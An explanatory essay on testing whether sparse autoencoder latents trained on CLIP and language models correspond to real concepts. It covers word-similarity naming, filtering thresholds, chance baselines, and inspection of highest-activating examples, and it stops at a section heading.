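# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features correspond to real concepts

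## What is being tested when a learned direction is called a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of directions from a list of thousands, most of which are unused for any given state. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. One seems to respond to smiling faces, another to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time. A label such as "smile" is a hypothesis about what one of those parts represents, and it can be wrong in several ways.

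### Activations and superposition

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each position in the list is a neuron. Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

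The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction in activation space, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so some overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks and left open how far the result applies to real ones.

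*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why the overlap is tolerable with an example in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently in 1 percent of inputs, both appear together in only one input in ten thousand, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance. A purely linear decoder recovers at most half. Superposition therefore works when features are rare, but recovering the features takes a nonlinear step.

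Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Two features at right angles to each other will produce them if their directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. In both cases, individual neurons are the wrong units to study, and the SAE is a method for finding better directions.

### What the autoencoder learns

The running example here is CLIP, a model that links images with text. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on several versions of it. In the version named ViT-L/14, CLIP turns every image into a vector x of 768 numbers, and their smallest SAE for that version expands these into 6,144. An encoder computes the larger vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

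z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the 6,144 entries of z is a latent (many papers call it a feature, or a neuron of the SAE). A latent fires on an input when its value is above zero. Each latent has a corresponding column of D, a vector of 768 numbers called its decoder direction. When the latent fires, the decoder multiplies this direction by the latent's value and adds the result to the reconstruction.

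Without some further pressure, nearly all latents could fire on every image. One remedy is a penalty. Training then minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₁₄₄),

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets the price of activity. The penalty has a side effect, since it shrinks the activations that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid it with a rule called TopK: keep the k largest entries, set the rest to zero, and minimise the reconstruction error alone. The design that Zaigrajew and colleagues propose, the Matryoshka SAE, applies TopK at several values of k during training, from 64 up to all 6,144, and adds up the errors. Once trained, it needs only the ReLU. The variant that puts more weight on small k leaves about 83 percent of its latents silent on an average photograph from the ImageNet collection,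 which means that roughly 1,050 fire, and it fails to account for only 0.7 percent of the variance in CLIP's vectors.

These objectives reward accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, and nothing in them refers to smiles or any other human concept. Gao and colleagues point out that the two goals stop being useful when pushed to the limit. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector and reconstruct perfectly with one latent firing at a time, but it would have no structure to interpret. The size of the dictionary is no guide to concepts either. The figure of 6,144 is eight times 768, and Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained SAEs with 12,288 and 24,576 latents on the same vectors. Shi and colleagues write that the extra width supplies candidate directions but does not establish that they are the model's features.

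Researchers expect SAE latents to be meaningful because of superposition. If the model builds its activations from sparse features, then the most efficient sparse description of those activations should use the same features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, call this a fundamental premise of the method, but their experiments are evidence against it. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure whether an SAE was working, as test loss does for most machine learning. They found none satisfactory and used a mixture of measures that included reading the examples by hand. The more recent *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines the quality of an SAE as the degree to which its latents align with meaningful features, which the training loss does not measure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse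 Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) likewise treats the standard training measures as diagnostics of training only, so other evidence is needed after training to establish that the latents are meaningful.

### CLIP's shared space for images and words

CLIP offers one kind of evidence that most networks do not. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes two encoders, one for images and one for text, each followed by a linear projection into a common space. Training used 400 million images with their accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, training pushes up the cosine similarity of each image with its own text and pushes down its similarity with all the others, which makes over a billion wrong pairings per batch. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1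 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.)

CLIP turns a photograph of a smile and the word "smile" into vectors in the same space, so one can measure the angle between them. Using these angles, and given only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best CLIP model matched 76.2 percent of images to the right name without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled examples.

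Each decoder direction of the SAE also has 768 entries, so one can compare it with a word's embedding in the same way. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for a large vocabulary. The best match for latent 3552 was "smile", with a cosine similarity of 0.59.

### Four claims in one label

Somebody who says "latent 3552 is the concept smile" could mean any of these, and usually means several at once:

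1. The latent fires on smiles.
2. It fires on little else.
3. Its decoder direction lies near CLIP's embedding of the word "smile".
4. CLIP itself represents smiles this way.

Bricken and colleagues use the word sensitivity for the first property: when the concept is present, the latent is usually on. Specificity is their word for the second: when the latent is on, the concept is usually present. This is not the specificity of medical statistics, and the difference can be large. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a smile, and that a latent fires on all of those and on 5 percent of the rest. Its sensitivity is 100 percent. A medical statistician would give its specificity as 95 percent, because it stays silent on 95 percent of the photographs without a smile. But it fires on 595 photographs in all, and only 100 of them show a smile, so in the sense used here its specificity is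 17 percent. (Elsewhere in machine learning this quantity is precision, and sensitivity is recall.)

Sensitivity and specificity need different samples. To measure sensitivity, one collects examples of smiles without consulting the latent and counts how many make it fire. To measure specificity, one checks for smiles in the inputs on which the latent fires, including those on which it fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues show how much weak activations matter, using a language-model latent that they identify with Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training data and 81 percent of the tokens (words or fragments of words) on which the latent is active. The latter share is 25 percent where the latent is barely active and 98 percent where it is highly active. The latent also fails to fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another latent fires instead.

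Whether specificity or sensitivity matters more depends on what the label is for. Bricken and colleagues put specificity first because they wanted to rule out polysemanticity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, argue for sensitivity using a hypothetical latent for harmful requests. Even if only harmful requests activate the latent, it may miss most of them, and studying it would then tell us about the requests it catches but little about how the model handles the rest. Looking at the inputs that activate a latent cannot reveal this problem, because the missed requests are not among them.

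A claim that a direction lies near a word's embedding is about geometry, and checking it takes only a vocabulary and cosine similarity. It is less closely related to claims about firing than it looks, because the encoder determines when a latent fires, while the direction compared with the word belongs to the decoder. Zaigrajew and colleagues start the two sets of weights as copies but let them develop separately. Nearness to a word also may not mean that the direction represents that word's concept. CLIP learned to match whole images with whole texts, so a vector might lie close to "smile" because of something that often accompanies smiles in captioned photographs, such as a posed portrait.

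The claim about CLIP itself is the hardest, partly because it is ambiguous. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature, and at least three of them could be meant here. The weakest is that information about smiles is present in the activations, where some decoder can extract it. This shows little on its own, because many properties of the input can be decoded even from networks with random weights. A stronger claim is that the direction is one of those from which the model builds its activations. This requires some argument that the SAE has recovered the right directions and not merely a workable set. A still stronger claim is that the model uses the direction. Testing this requires changing the latent, running the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour changes as the label predicts.

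Bricken and colleagues explain that intervention is needed because an SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the data that the network does not use. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, which links the latent to the model's behaviour. The test is less direct with CLIP because the SAE works on CLIP's final output. There are no later layers to affect, so an intervention's effect can be measured only in a system built on that output, such as an image search or a classifier.

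*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a particle-physics network, makes a similar division in a four-stage protocol. The association stage ranks latents by how well they track a labelled concept, then re-tests the ranking on separate data. The selectivity stage checks whether a latent tracks the concept or a nuisance variable correlated with it. The last two stages are interventions, with removal deleting the latent to see whether a prediction gets worse and writing adding it to see whether the prediction moves in the expected direction. A latent counts as causal only if its effect is large, specific to the concept and bigger than that of control latents that fire about equally often. The protocol does not include nearness to a word, which suggests that such nearness is more a convenience of models like CLIP than a necessary part of having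 a concept.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

All of this takes for granted that we know what the concept is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, propose a definition plain enough to calculate with: a concept is the set of inputs to which it applies. A latent also defines a set, namely the inputs on which it fires. So does a group of latents, if one counts only the inputs on which every member fires. Asking whether an SAE has learned a concept then means comparing two sets. Write C for the concept and θ for the set belonging to the latent or group. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of agreement:

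- **Detection:** θ covers C, apart from cases of zero probability. It may cover much else besides.
- **Separation:** within the data under study, θ contains every member of C and nothing outside it. When the match is imperfect, the error is the total probability of the missed members and the wrongly included inputs.
- **Approximation:** the same comparison over the whole space of possible activation vectors, including regions where the data has no points. The mismatch, weighted by a chosen probability distribution, must be no larger than a tolerance ε.

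A dataset might contain eight photographs: three smiling faces, two frowning faces and three cars. Latent A fires on all five faces. Latent B fires on the three smiling faces and the three cars, perhaps because a radiator grille resembles a row of teeth. Each latent detects "smile", but neither separates it, since A has a specificity of 3 in 5 and B of 3 in 6. Both latents fire together only on the three smiling faces, so the pair separates the concept in this dataset. If both also fire on a crocodile with its mouth open, which the dataset lacked, the pair covers more than smiles. If such cases carry 4 percent of the weight in the wider space and there are no other errors, the smallest tolerance within which the pair approximates "smile" is 0.04.

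Detection is perfect sensitivity, and separation is both perfect sensitivity and perfect specificity on a given dataset. The definitions do not cover the other two claims, about the word's embedding and about what the model uses. They also treat faint and strong activations alike, so they would not show the contrast between 25 and 98 percent in the Arabic latent.

A concept can be present in an SAE without belonging to any single latent. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if such a boundary can put all the members on one side and everything else on the other. A concept surrounded by others needs several boundaries. Zhang and colleagues tested such a concept in an artificial two-dimensional dataset, measuring the match with the F1 score, which equals 1 for a perfect match. The best single latent reached 0.405, and seven latents together reached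 0.887.

The same team also tried the comparison on 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, using an unambiguous kind of concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. The set of tokens that latent fired on came close to the letter's set in only 5 percent of cases. Most of the latents' sets were too wide. The one for "b" also included "getBean" and "listBox", and the latents in general tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second position, so the SAE had learned something like "this letter near the start". A written rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, which most people would accept as confirmation, but its F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was 0.55.

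## Naming a direction by its similarity to words

One way to name a latent is to find the word whose CLIP embedding is closest in direction to the latent's decoder vector. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan et al., 2024) introduced this method for SAEs trained on CLIP, in order to build image classifiers that explain each decision as a sum of named concepts. Earlier classifiers of this kind started from a list of concepts chosen for the task, with no guarantee that CLIP could detect them. Rao and colleagues instead used an SAE to find the directions first, then named them.

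Their argument for the method is short. If an SAE really does split CLIP's image vectors into separate concepts, each decoder direction should resemble the embedding of a word that CLIP has learned to expect in a caption. Their decoder has no offset, so when a single latent fires, the output is just that latent's direction, stretched. Naming the direction then amounts to finding the best one-word caption for an imaginary image that contains one concept and nothing else. Cosine similarity is the natural measure because CLIP's training optimises it. (The formula in the paper selects the word with the lowest cosine, evidently a misprint for the highest.)

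### The procedure

Zaigrajew and colleagues took over the method for their own SAEs. It has five steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary. Theirs consists of the most frequent single words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.
2. Pass each word through CLIP's text encoder to get its embedding.
3. Preprocess the embedding as in training. This means subtracting an average (one for images, another for text) and rescaling so that the average length is √768, or about 28.
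4. Take the cosine of the result with every decoder direction.
5. Keep the best match.

The cosine in step 4 is the concept similarity score. For a decoder direction d and a word vector v,

score(d, v) = d · v / (‖d‖ ‖v‖).

The whole calculation is one matrix multiplication. It needs no images, and no language model to propose descriptions, which makes it cheap.

Step 5 always produces a word, because some word must be the closest even if none is close. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this as the first limitation of the procedure, and they add filters to address it. The instructions for a survey by Rao and colleagues show a set of images under the word "specified" as an example of a set with no evident common theme.

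### Whether higher scores go with better names

Rao and colleagues tested whether latents with higher scores have more accurate names, using an SAE with 8,192 latents trained on the 1,024-dimensional vectors of a CLIP ResNet-50. They ranked the latents by their score with the assigned word and randomly drew five from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For each latent, 22 people saw the assigned word and the twelve images that activated the latent most, four from each of three datasets. The participants rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognisable concept, and then whether the word described it.

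Ratings for a shared concept fell as the score fell, and were poor in the bottom group. A low score therefore often means that the latent has no clear theme. It can also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right name, since the study found some latents with consistent images but a poor name. The study used five latents per group and recruited respondents internally, so it provides good evidence of a trend but no basis for choosing a cut-off.

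A second test used photographs of scenes that people had labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used the attributes as the vocabulary, discarded poorly aligned latents and merged those that received the same name. They then compared the attributes predicted for each image with the true ones using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes in both sets divided by the number in either. The named latents scored 18.3 out of 100, and an earlier method had scored 15.7 in a similar setting. Comparing CLIP's embedding of the image directly with that of each attribute, without the SAE, scored 22.0. The names therefore carry information about the images, though somewhat less than CLIP provides on its own.

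### Three filters

Zaigrajew and colleagues first reverse the matching, going from a best latent for each word to a best word for each latent, because they found that this reduces spurious assignments. They then apply three filters:

- **Similarity threshold:** the score must exceed 0.42.
- **Ratio test:** the best score must be more than twice the second best.
- **One concept per latent:** where several words match the same latent, only the highest-scoring word counts.

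The last filter is needed because the vocabulary contains variants such as "bird" and "birdie". After filtering, a person checks the top few words for each latent. If they all name dog breeds, for example, the latent may stand for the broader concept "dog".

Zaigrajew and colleagues report how many matches pass the similarity threshold. They say they started from 37,445 neurons at the smallest SAE size, but that SAE has only 6,144 latents, so the number must refer to something else, almost certainly the number of words in the vocabulary. One reason to think so is that the reported percentages fit 37,445 as the total. The text says that about 10 percent passed the threshold for TopK SAEs, and 1 to 3 percent for ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. The table has 4,081 matches above the threshold for one TopK SAE and 1,136 for a Matryoshka SAE, which are 10.9 and 3.0 percent of 37,445.

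The filtering also suggests that the 1,136 matches are words rather than latents. Requiring one concept per latent reduces them to 237, but this filter would remove nothing if each match were a latent already paired with its best word. If the matches are words, about five share each of the 237 latents on average, which is plausible for a list that contains both "bird" and "birdie". The size of the word list also fits this reading. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of concept naming, builds a word list from LAION captions by the same approach and describes it as the 40,000 most frequent words, with unsuitable captions filtered out.

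The table below gives the counts for SAEs with 6,144 latents, and its headings follow this reading. The last column gives the survivors for SAEs four times as large. Here λ is the penalty on activity, and k is the number of latents allowed to fire. Matryoshka (RW) puts more weight on small k, while Matryoshka (UW) weights every k equally.

| SAE | Words scoring above 0.42 | Latents that best match some word | Both conditions | Ratio test alone | All filters | All filters, 24,576 latents |
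|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 3,308 | 2,740 | 874 | 380 | 97 | 16 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 896 | 2,372 | 217 | 395 | 29 | 7 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 351 | 4,116 | 77 | 169 | 8 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 4,081 | 2,755 | 1,021 | 999 | 216 | 203 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 3,797 | 2,557 | 873 | 1,322 | 238 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 943 | 1,883 | 168 | 1,579 | 134 | 127 |
| Matryoshka (RW) | 1,136 | 1,628 | 237 | 1,429 | 140 | 121 |
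| Matryoshka (UW) | 907 | 1,517 | 195 | 1,254 | 125 | 98 |

For the Matryoshka (RW) SAE, 140 concepts pass every filter. Each belongs to a different latent, so 2.3 percent of the 6,144 latents have a valid name. The share is 3.9 percent for the best TopK SAE and 0.1 percent for the least sparse ReLU SAE.

Zaigrajew and colleagues say the higher counts for sparser SAEs support the idea that sparsity makes latents specialise. The pattern holds, but the ranking of the SAEs depends on the filter. The sparsest ReLU SAE has almost three times as many words with a similarity above 0.42 as the Matryoshka (RW) SAE, but fewer that also pass the ratio test. They also warn that the low totals don't prove the SAEs learned few concepts, because much of the vocabulary consists of words with little meaning of their own and many others are near-duplicates.

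### What the ratio test compares

Zaigrajew and colleagues define the ratio test as a comparison between the best and second-best words for a latent. A latent for the colour blue would fail this test because the vocabulary also contains "blau" and "bleu", which name the same colour and should score nearly as high as "blue".

The counts suggest that the ratio test may compare the best and second-best latents for a word, rather than the best and second-best words for a latent as stated. For the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03, the number of matches that pass the ratio test alone falls from 380 to 45 as the dictionary grows from 6,144 latents to 24,576. The stated definition gives no obvious reason for this fall, since adding latents doesn't change the candidate words for each latent, but it does add candidate latents for each word. This reading also better fits the test's stated purpose of avoiding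 "distributed representations".

If so, the test penalises feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several latents. For example, two latents that each respond to some smiles might score 0.50 and 0.45 with "smile", and both would fail. On either reading, a latent can fail for reasons that have little to do with whether it fires on the concept, so a failed ratio test is weak evidence that the name is wrong.

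### The offset problem

The offset b, which the encoder subtracts from every input, is called the pre-activation bias. Zaigrajew and colleagues first subtracted b from each word's embedding too, as matching the training preprocessing would seem to require. The best scores then averaged around 0.1, with the highest at about 0.15 to 0.2. When they stopped subtracting b, the scores rose, and those above 0.42 corresponded to correct concepts. Matches they checked by hand had scored about 0.2 with b subtracted and about 0.5 without the subtraction. More than 95 percent of words kept the same best latent after the change. They concluded that the lower scores underestimated the matches, so they chose not to subtract b.

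A small example shows how much an offset can do to a cosine. Suppose that vectors have three coordinates: the first for something that all words share, the second for smiling and the third for cars. A latent has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Without any offset, the words and their scores are:

- "smile" = (0, 1, 0), score 0.80
- "car" = (0, 0, 1), score 0

Now add 1 to the first coordinate of every word:

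- "smile" = (1, 1, 0), score (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.99
- "car" = (1, 0, 1), score 0.6/√2 = 0.42

"Car" has nothing to do with this latent beyond what all words share, yet it has just reached the threshold (0.424, to be exact). "Smile" still ranks first, so checking the ranking would not reveal the problem. With an offset of 2 instead of 1, the scores become 0.89 and 0.54. The pair now fails the ratio test because the best score is only 1.7 times the second best, although the latent's relation to the two words has not changed.

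The opposite error, subtracting an offset that the words don't contain, is just as easy to make. If a latent's direction is exactly that of "smile", (0, 1, 0), and the words contain no offset, the score is 1. Subtracting an offset of (2, 0, 0) changes the word to (−2, 1, 0) and lowers the score to 0.45.

This second error may explain the low scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the SAE on image vectors after subtracting their average. Latents are never negative, so their contributions do not average to zero, and b has to cancel their average contribution for the reconstructions to be accurate. Subtracting b from a word's vector therefore adds that average contribution to it, which would weaken any match. This would support the decision to keep b in, but it is an inference from the equations, and Zaigrajew and colleagues do not test it.

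The check on the best latents shows that the choice hardly affects which latent scores highest for a given word. But the threshold applies to the size of the score, which more than doubled, so the check does not settle the matter either. The 0.42 threshold is specific to one version of CLIP, one way of centring the vectors and one treatment of b. The model card for the released SAEs, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*, lists versions trained with and without centring, and 0.42 may not mean the same for both. The threshold has to be set again for a different model.

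### How high a score chance can produce

A threshold is easier to judge when compared with the score that meaningless directions would reach. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't give that score for their matching, and the rough calculation that follows is not theirs.

Suppose that the 6,144 decoder directions were random, spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions. The cosine between any one of them and a fixed word would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The best of N such cosines is, on average, at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. For a single word, that gives

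√(2 ln 6144 / 768) ≈ 0.15.

By chance, the best match for a single latent among 37,445 words would score 0.17, and the best match among all pairs of words and latents would score about 0.22. By this standard, a score of 0.42 is far above chance, as is the 0.59 for "smile".

By contrast, the scores after subtracting b average 0.1, which is lower than random directions would typically score. Yet the highest-scoring latents were mostly the same as before, and the hand check found good matches among them. An assumption behind the calculation must therefore be wrong, most likely the even spread. Real embeddings share common components and vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation in words and latents fell within 100 dimensions, the same formula would put the best chance score for a word at about 0.42, which is the threshold.

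Chance similarity could therefore be higher than 0.15, so 0.15 is not a safe baseline. A better baseline is to run the same matching on an untrained SAE or on directions that share the statistics of real embeddings. The chance level given by the formula also varies from model to model. It is 0.13 for the ResNet-50 SAE of Rao and colleagues, and 0.19 for an SAE with 8,192 latents on a CLIP version with 512-number vectors.

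### Words that are missing, and words that mean the same

A name can only be as good as the vocabulary it is chosen from. Rao and colleagues show this by varying their vocabulary, the 20,000 most frequent English words. Two of their latents were named "bridge", although their images showed different kinds of bridge. When "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" were added, each latent received the name that fitted its images. When the vocabulary lacked "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and a well-known suspension bridge respectively. Similarly, the names of two latents for trees changed from "tree" to "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a larger vocabulary, and to "ornaments" and "branches" with a smaller one.

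The wrong names here are harder to catch because they are not random. Someone who reads "prague" without looking at the images might conclude that CLIP has a unit for the Czech city. The similarity score might also be fairly high, since the direction does lie near that word. The method finds the nearest word on a list, but the distance to that word does not show whether a better name exists outside the list.

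Adding words to the vocabulary also causes problems. Frequent words in web captions include fragments and symbols (such as "6" and "h"), translations, and spelling variants. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that a general word such as "mammal" may score well with both a cat latent and a dog latent, and so end up as the label of one of them. The results also change with the word list. The matching scores released with their SAEs use a vocabulary of 20,000 words, so a count made from those files will not reproduce the numbers in the table above.

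### The gap between images and text

The method also assumes that an image of a smile and the word "smile" have similar vectors. But CLIP's training only makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones, and images and texts still occupy largely separate regions of the shared space. Subtracting separate averages from the image and text vectors, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do, removes the difference between the centres of the two regions, but not differences in how the vectors vary around those centres.

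The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that, in SAEs trained on CLIP and three similar models, most concepts activate only for images or only for text. It introduces a measure, the bridge score, to find image latents and text latents that correspond in meaning. If an SAE trained on both kinds of data tends to learn separate latents for the picture and the word, there is no particular reason to expect a latent learned from images alone to align exactly with a word's embedding. A good image latent may therefore score too low to pass the threshold.

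### How CFM names its concepts

Wittenmayer and colleagues address several of these problems. Their concept foundation model applies an SAE with 8,192 latents to each of 196 small patches of an image rather than to the whole image. This SAE is also called a Matryoshka SAE, but its design differs from that of Zaigrajew and colleagues. Its latents are divided into six groups, and training requires the first group alone to reconstruct the vector, then the first two together, and so on. The early latents learn coarse concepts, and later ones learn what the early ones miss.

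Plain matching works well for the early latents and fails for many later ones. One later latent responds to baked potatoes, but an earlier latent already supplies the general potato direction, so the later one holds only the difference between baked potatoes and potatoes in general. The word nearest to that difference was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

The remedy is to name the whole instead of the difference. CFM treats latent A as a parent of latent B if A is active at least 75 percent of the time when B is, with patches weighted by how strongly B fires. It then builds a vector for B by adding up

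- the decoder's offset b,
- B's own direction, multiplied by its average activation on the 30 patches where it fires most strongly, and
- the direction of each parent, multiplied by the parent's average activation on those patches and by the strength of the link.

Multiplying the directions by 1.33 keeps b from dominating the sum. The sum approximates the vector that the SAE would produce for a typical patch on which B fires, and CFM compares this approximation with the words. The method now finds the right name for the baked-potato latent.

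This handles the offset more cleanly, since both sides of the comparison are now complete embeddings. However, the name "baked potato" now describes what a patch contains when the latent and its parents are active together, rather than what the latent itself contributes. Switching off only this latent might leave a reconstruction that still resembles a potato.

CFM also has a much larger vocabulary. Wittenmayer and colleagues combine common English words, frequent words and word pairs from LAION captions, and the more concrete entries from lists of words and phrases that people have rated for concreteness. They embed each entry in thirty short phrases, ten suited to nouns ("a photo of a ..."), ten to verbs and ten to adjectives, and average the embeddings within each set. They then use the highest of the entry's three scores. Using only the phrases suited to nouns would bias the names towards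 nouns, because CLIP's text encoder is sensitive to grammar.

They tested the names in two ways. In the first, paid annotators saw the top five images for a latent, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote a label of one or two words. A language model then measured how similar these labels were to the assigned names. The assigned names were closer to the labels than names drawn at random from CFM's own list, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. This shows that the names as a whole are better than random, but not what share of them are correct.

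The second test compared CFM with the two earlier systems. For each photograph in a standard collection of everyday scenes, GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, judged whether the ten most active named concepts were present. A system that named only common objects would do well by luck, so Wittenmayer and colleagues repeated the test with ten random names from each system's list. GPT-5 mini judged CFM's most active concepts present 42.8 percentage points more often than its random ones. The difference was 26.2 points for the SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues and 20.4 for that of Rao and colleagues.

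CFM differs from the other two in its SAE, training images and use of patches as well as its naming rule, so better naming may not explain the whole gain. The judge also checked only whether the named thing was in the picture. A latent that fires on roads but is named "car" would often pass, because photographs of roads usually include cars.

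## Inspecting the images and texts with the highest activations

The similarity score compares a decoder direction with a word and does not use the inputs that activate the latent. The most common way to check a label is to look at some of those inputs. Researchers run a dataset through the model and the SAE, record one latent's value on every input, and inspect the few inputs with the highest values, called the latent's highest-activating examples. The label passes if these examples share the property it names.

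Zaigrajew and colleagues inspected the images from ImageNet and the captions from Conceptual Captions (CC3M) that most strongly activated each feature. CC3M is a collection of web images with descriptions, in which general words such as "person" and "football player" replace most names. The SAE was trained only on images, but it processes a caption's CLIP vector in the same way as an image's.

### Whether the accepted labels are the best ones

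Zaigrajew and colleagues show the top examples for six latents whose names passed their filters. For "smile" (similarity 0.59), the top eight captions all contain "smile", "smiles" or "smiling". They range from "portrait of a senior man smiling" to "because this smile can cure the blues", which doesn't describe a particular face. The label fits, but we can't tell from these captions whether the latent responds to the facial expression or the word, since none describes a grin or a laugh without using a form of "smile". Several captions also suggest posed photographs, so "smiling portrait" is another possible label.

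The top captions for the latent named "trio" (0.61) are better evidence than those for "smile", although the two similarity scores are almost equal. None of the top five contains "trio", and only one contains "three". Most of the others mention people who add up to three, as in "person , person and myself before the race". A latent that responded to the word itself could not produce this list. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the concept as groups of three, which would include three apples, but the captions support only "three people".

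For "questions" (0.53), the top five captions include two direct questions, a report of somebody asking questions, an animal that "wants to know" something and a quiz-like instruction to name a team. They all involve a request for an answer, so "asking" or "quiz" would fit about as well. It is also unclear which photographs should count as matches, because the latent would have to respond to something associated with questions, such as a question mark, rather than to a question itself.

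The label "alcoholic" (0.52) looks too broad. Five of its top six captions mention beer, and the sixth describes empty alcohol bottles after a party. None mentions wine or spirits. "Beer" would describe the list better, and checking whether the latent fires on a glass of wine could decide between the two labels. The label "heart" (0.50) is ambiguous. Most of its captions describe heart-shaped objects, one reads "love is in the air", and none concerns the organ. The label "runnin" (0.55) is a clipped spelling of "running", which appears in nearly all of that latent's captions.

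These last labels are also evidence about what the ratio test compares. If it compares the two best words for a latent, "running" can score at most 0.275 where "runnin" scores 0.55, and "beer" at most 0.26 where "alcoholic" scores 0.52. Scores that low are hard to believe for words so close in meaning, and a list of frequent caption words very probably contains both "running" and "beer". It is therefore more likely that the test compares the two best latents for a word. In that case, "beer" could be closer to the latent than "alcoholic" and have failed the test only because a second latent is also close to "beer".

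### What photographs and captions show together

Photographs and captions have almost nothing in common on the surface, so each rules out explanations that the other leaves open. A response to the letters of "smile" would explain the captions but not the photographs of smiling faces, and a response to soft studio lighting would explain the photographs but not the caption about curing the blues. Agreement between the two is therefore stronger evidence than either alone. The captions also test the latent on a kind of input that the SAE never saw in training.

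However, the highest-activating examples are not fully independent of the latent's name. The SAE's encoder weights began as a copy of its decoder directions, and the name "smile" was chosen because its text embedding lies near this latent's decoder direction. Captions containing the word tend to have embeddings in the same region, so they also tend to activate the latent strongly. Their high ranking is therefore partly the same evidence as the similarity score. The photographs provide more new evidence because they were not used to choose the name. The captions for "trio" also provide some, because they express the concept without using the word.

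Even if the top images and texts all show the same concept, the latent may represent something else that tends to appear with it in both. For example, a latent that seems to represent smiling could instead represent posed portraits, because the same photographs and captions could rank highest either way. To rule this out, we would need to test the latent on images and captions of people smiling outside posed portraits, and of posed portraits where nobody smiles.

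### Multimodal neurons and the Golden Gate Bridge

Interest in units that respond across different kinds of input goes back to neuroscience. OpenAI's account of its CLIP work cites the "Halle Berry" neuron, a human brain cell that responds to photographs of the actress, sketches of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP, though these were neurons of the model itself rather than SAE latents. The best known responds to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". The team found this neuron by looking through its highest-activating images.

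The "text" in that case was a picture of the word, so all the evidence went through CLIP's image encoder. This shows that CLIP can recognize writing in images. OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. In later work, a photograph may therefore rank at the top because of writing in it.

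Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent, from a dictionary of about 34 million, has top examples that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also fires on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Its response therefore carries over from text to images, the opposite direction to the CLIP latents. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the latent also responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, so it must respond to more than the English words "Golden Gate".

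### When captions stop being informative

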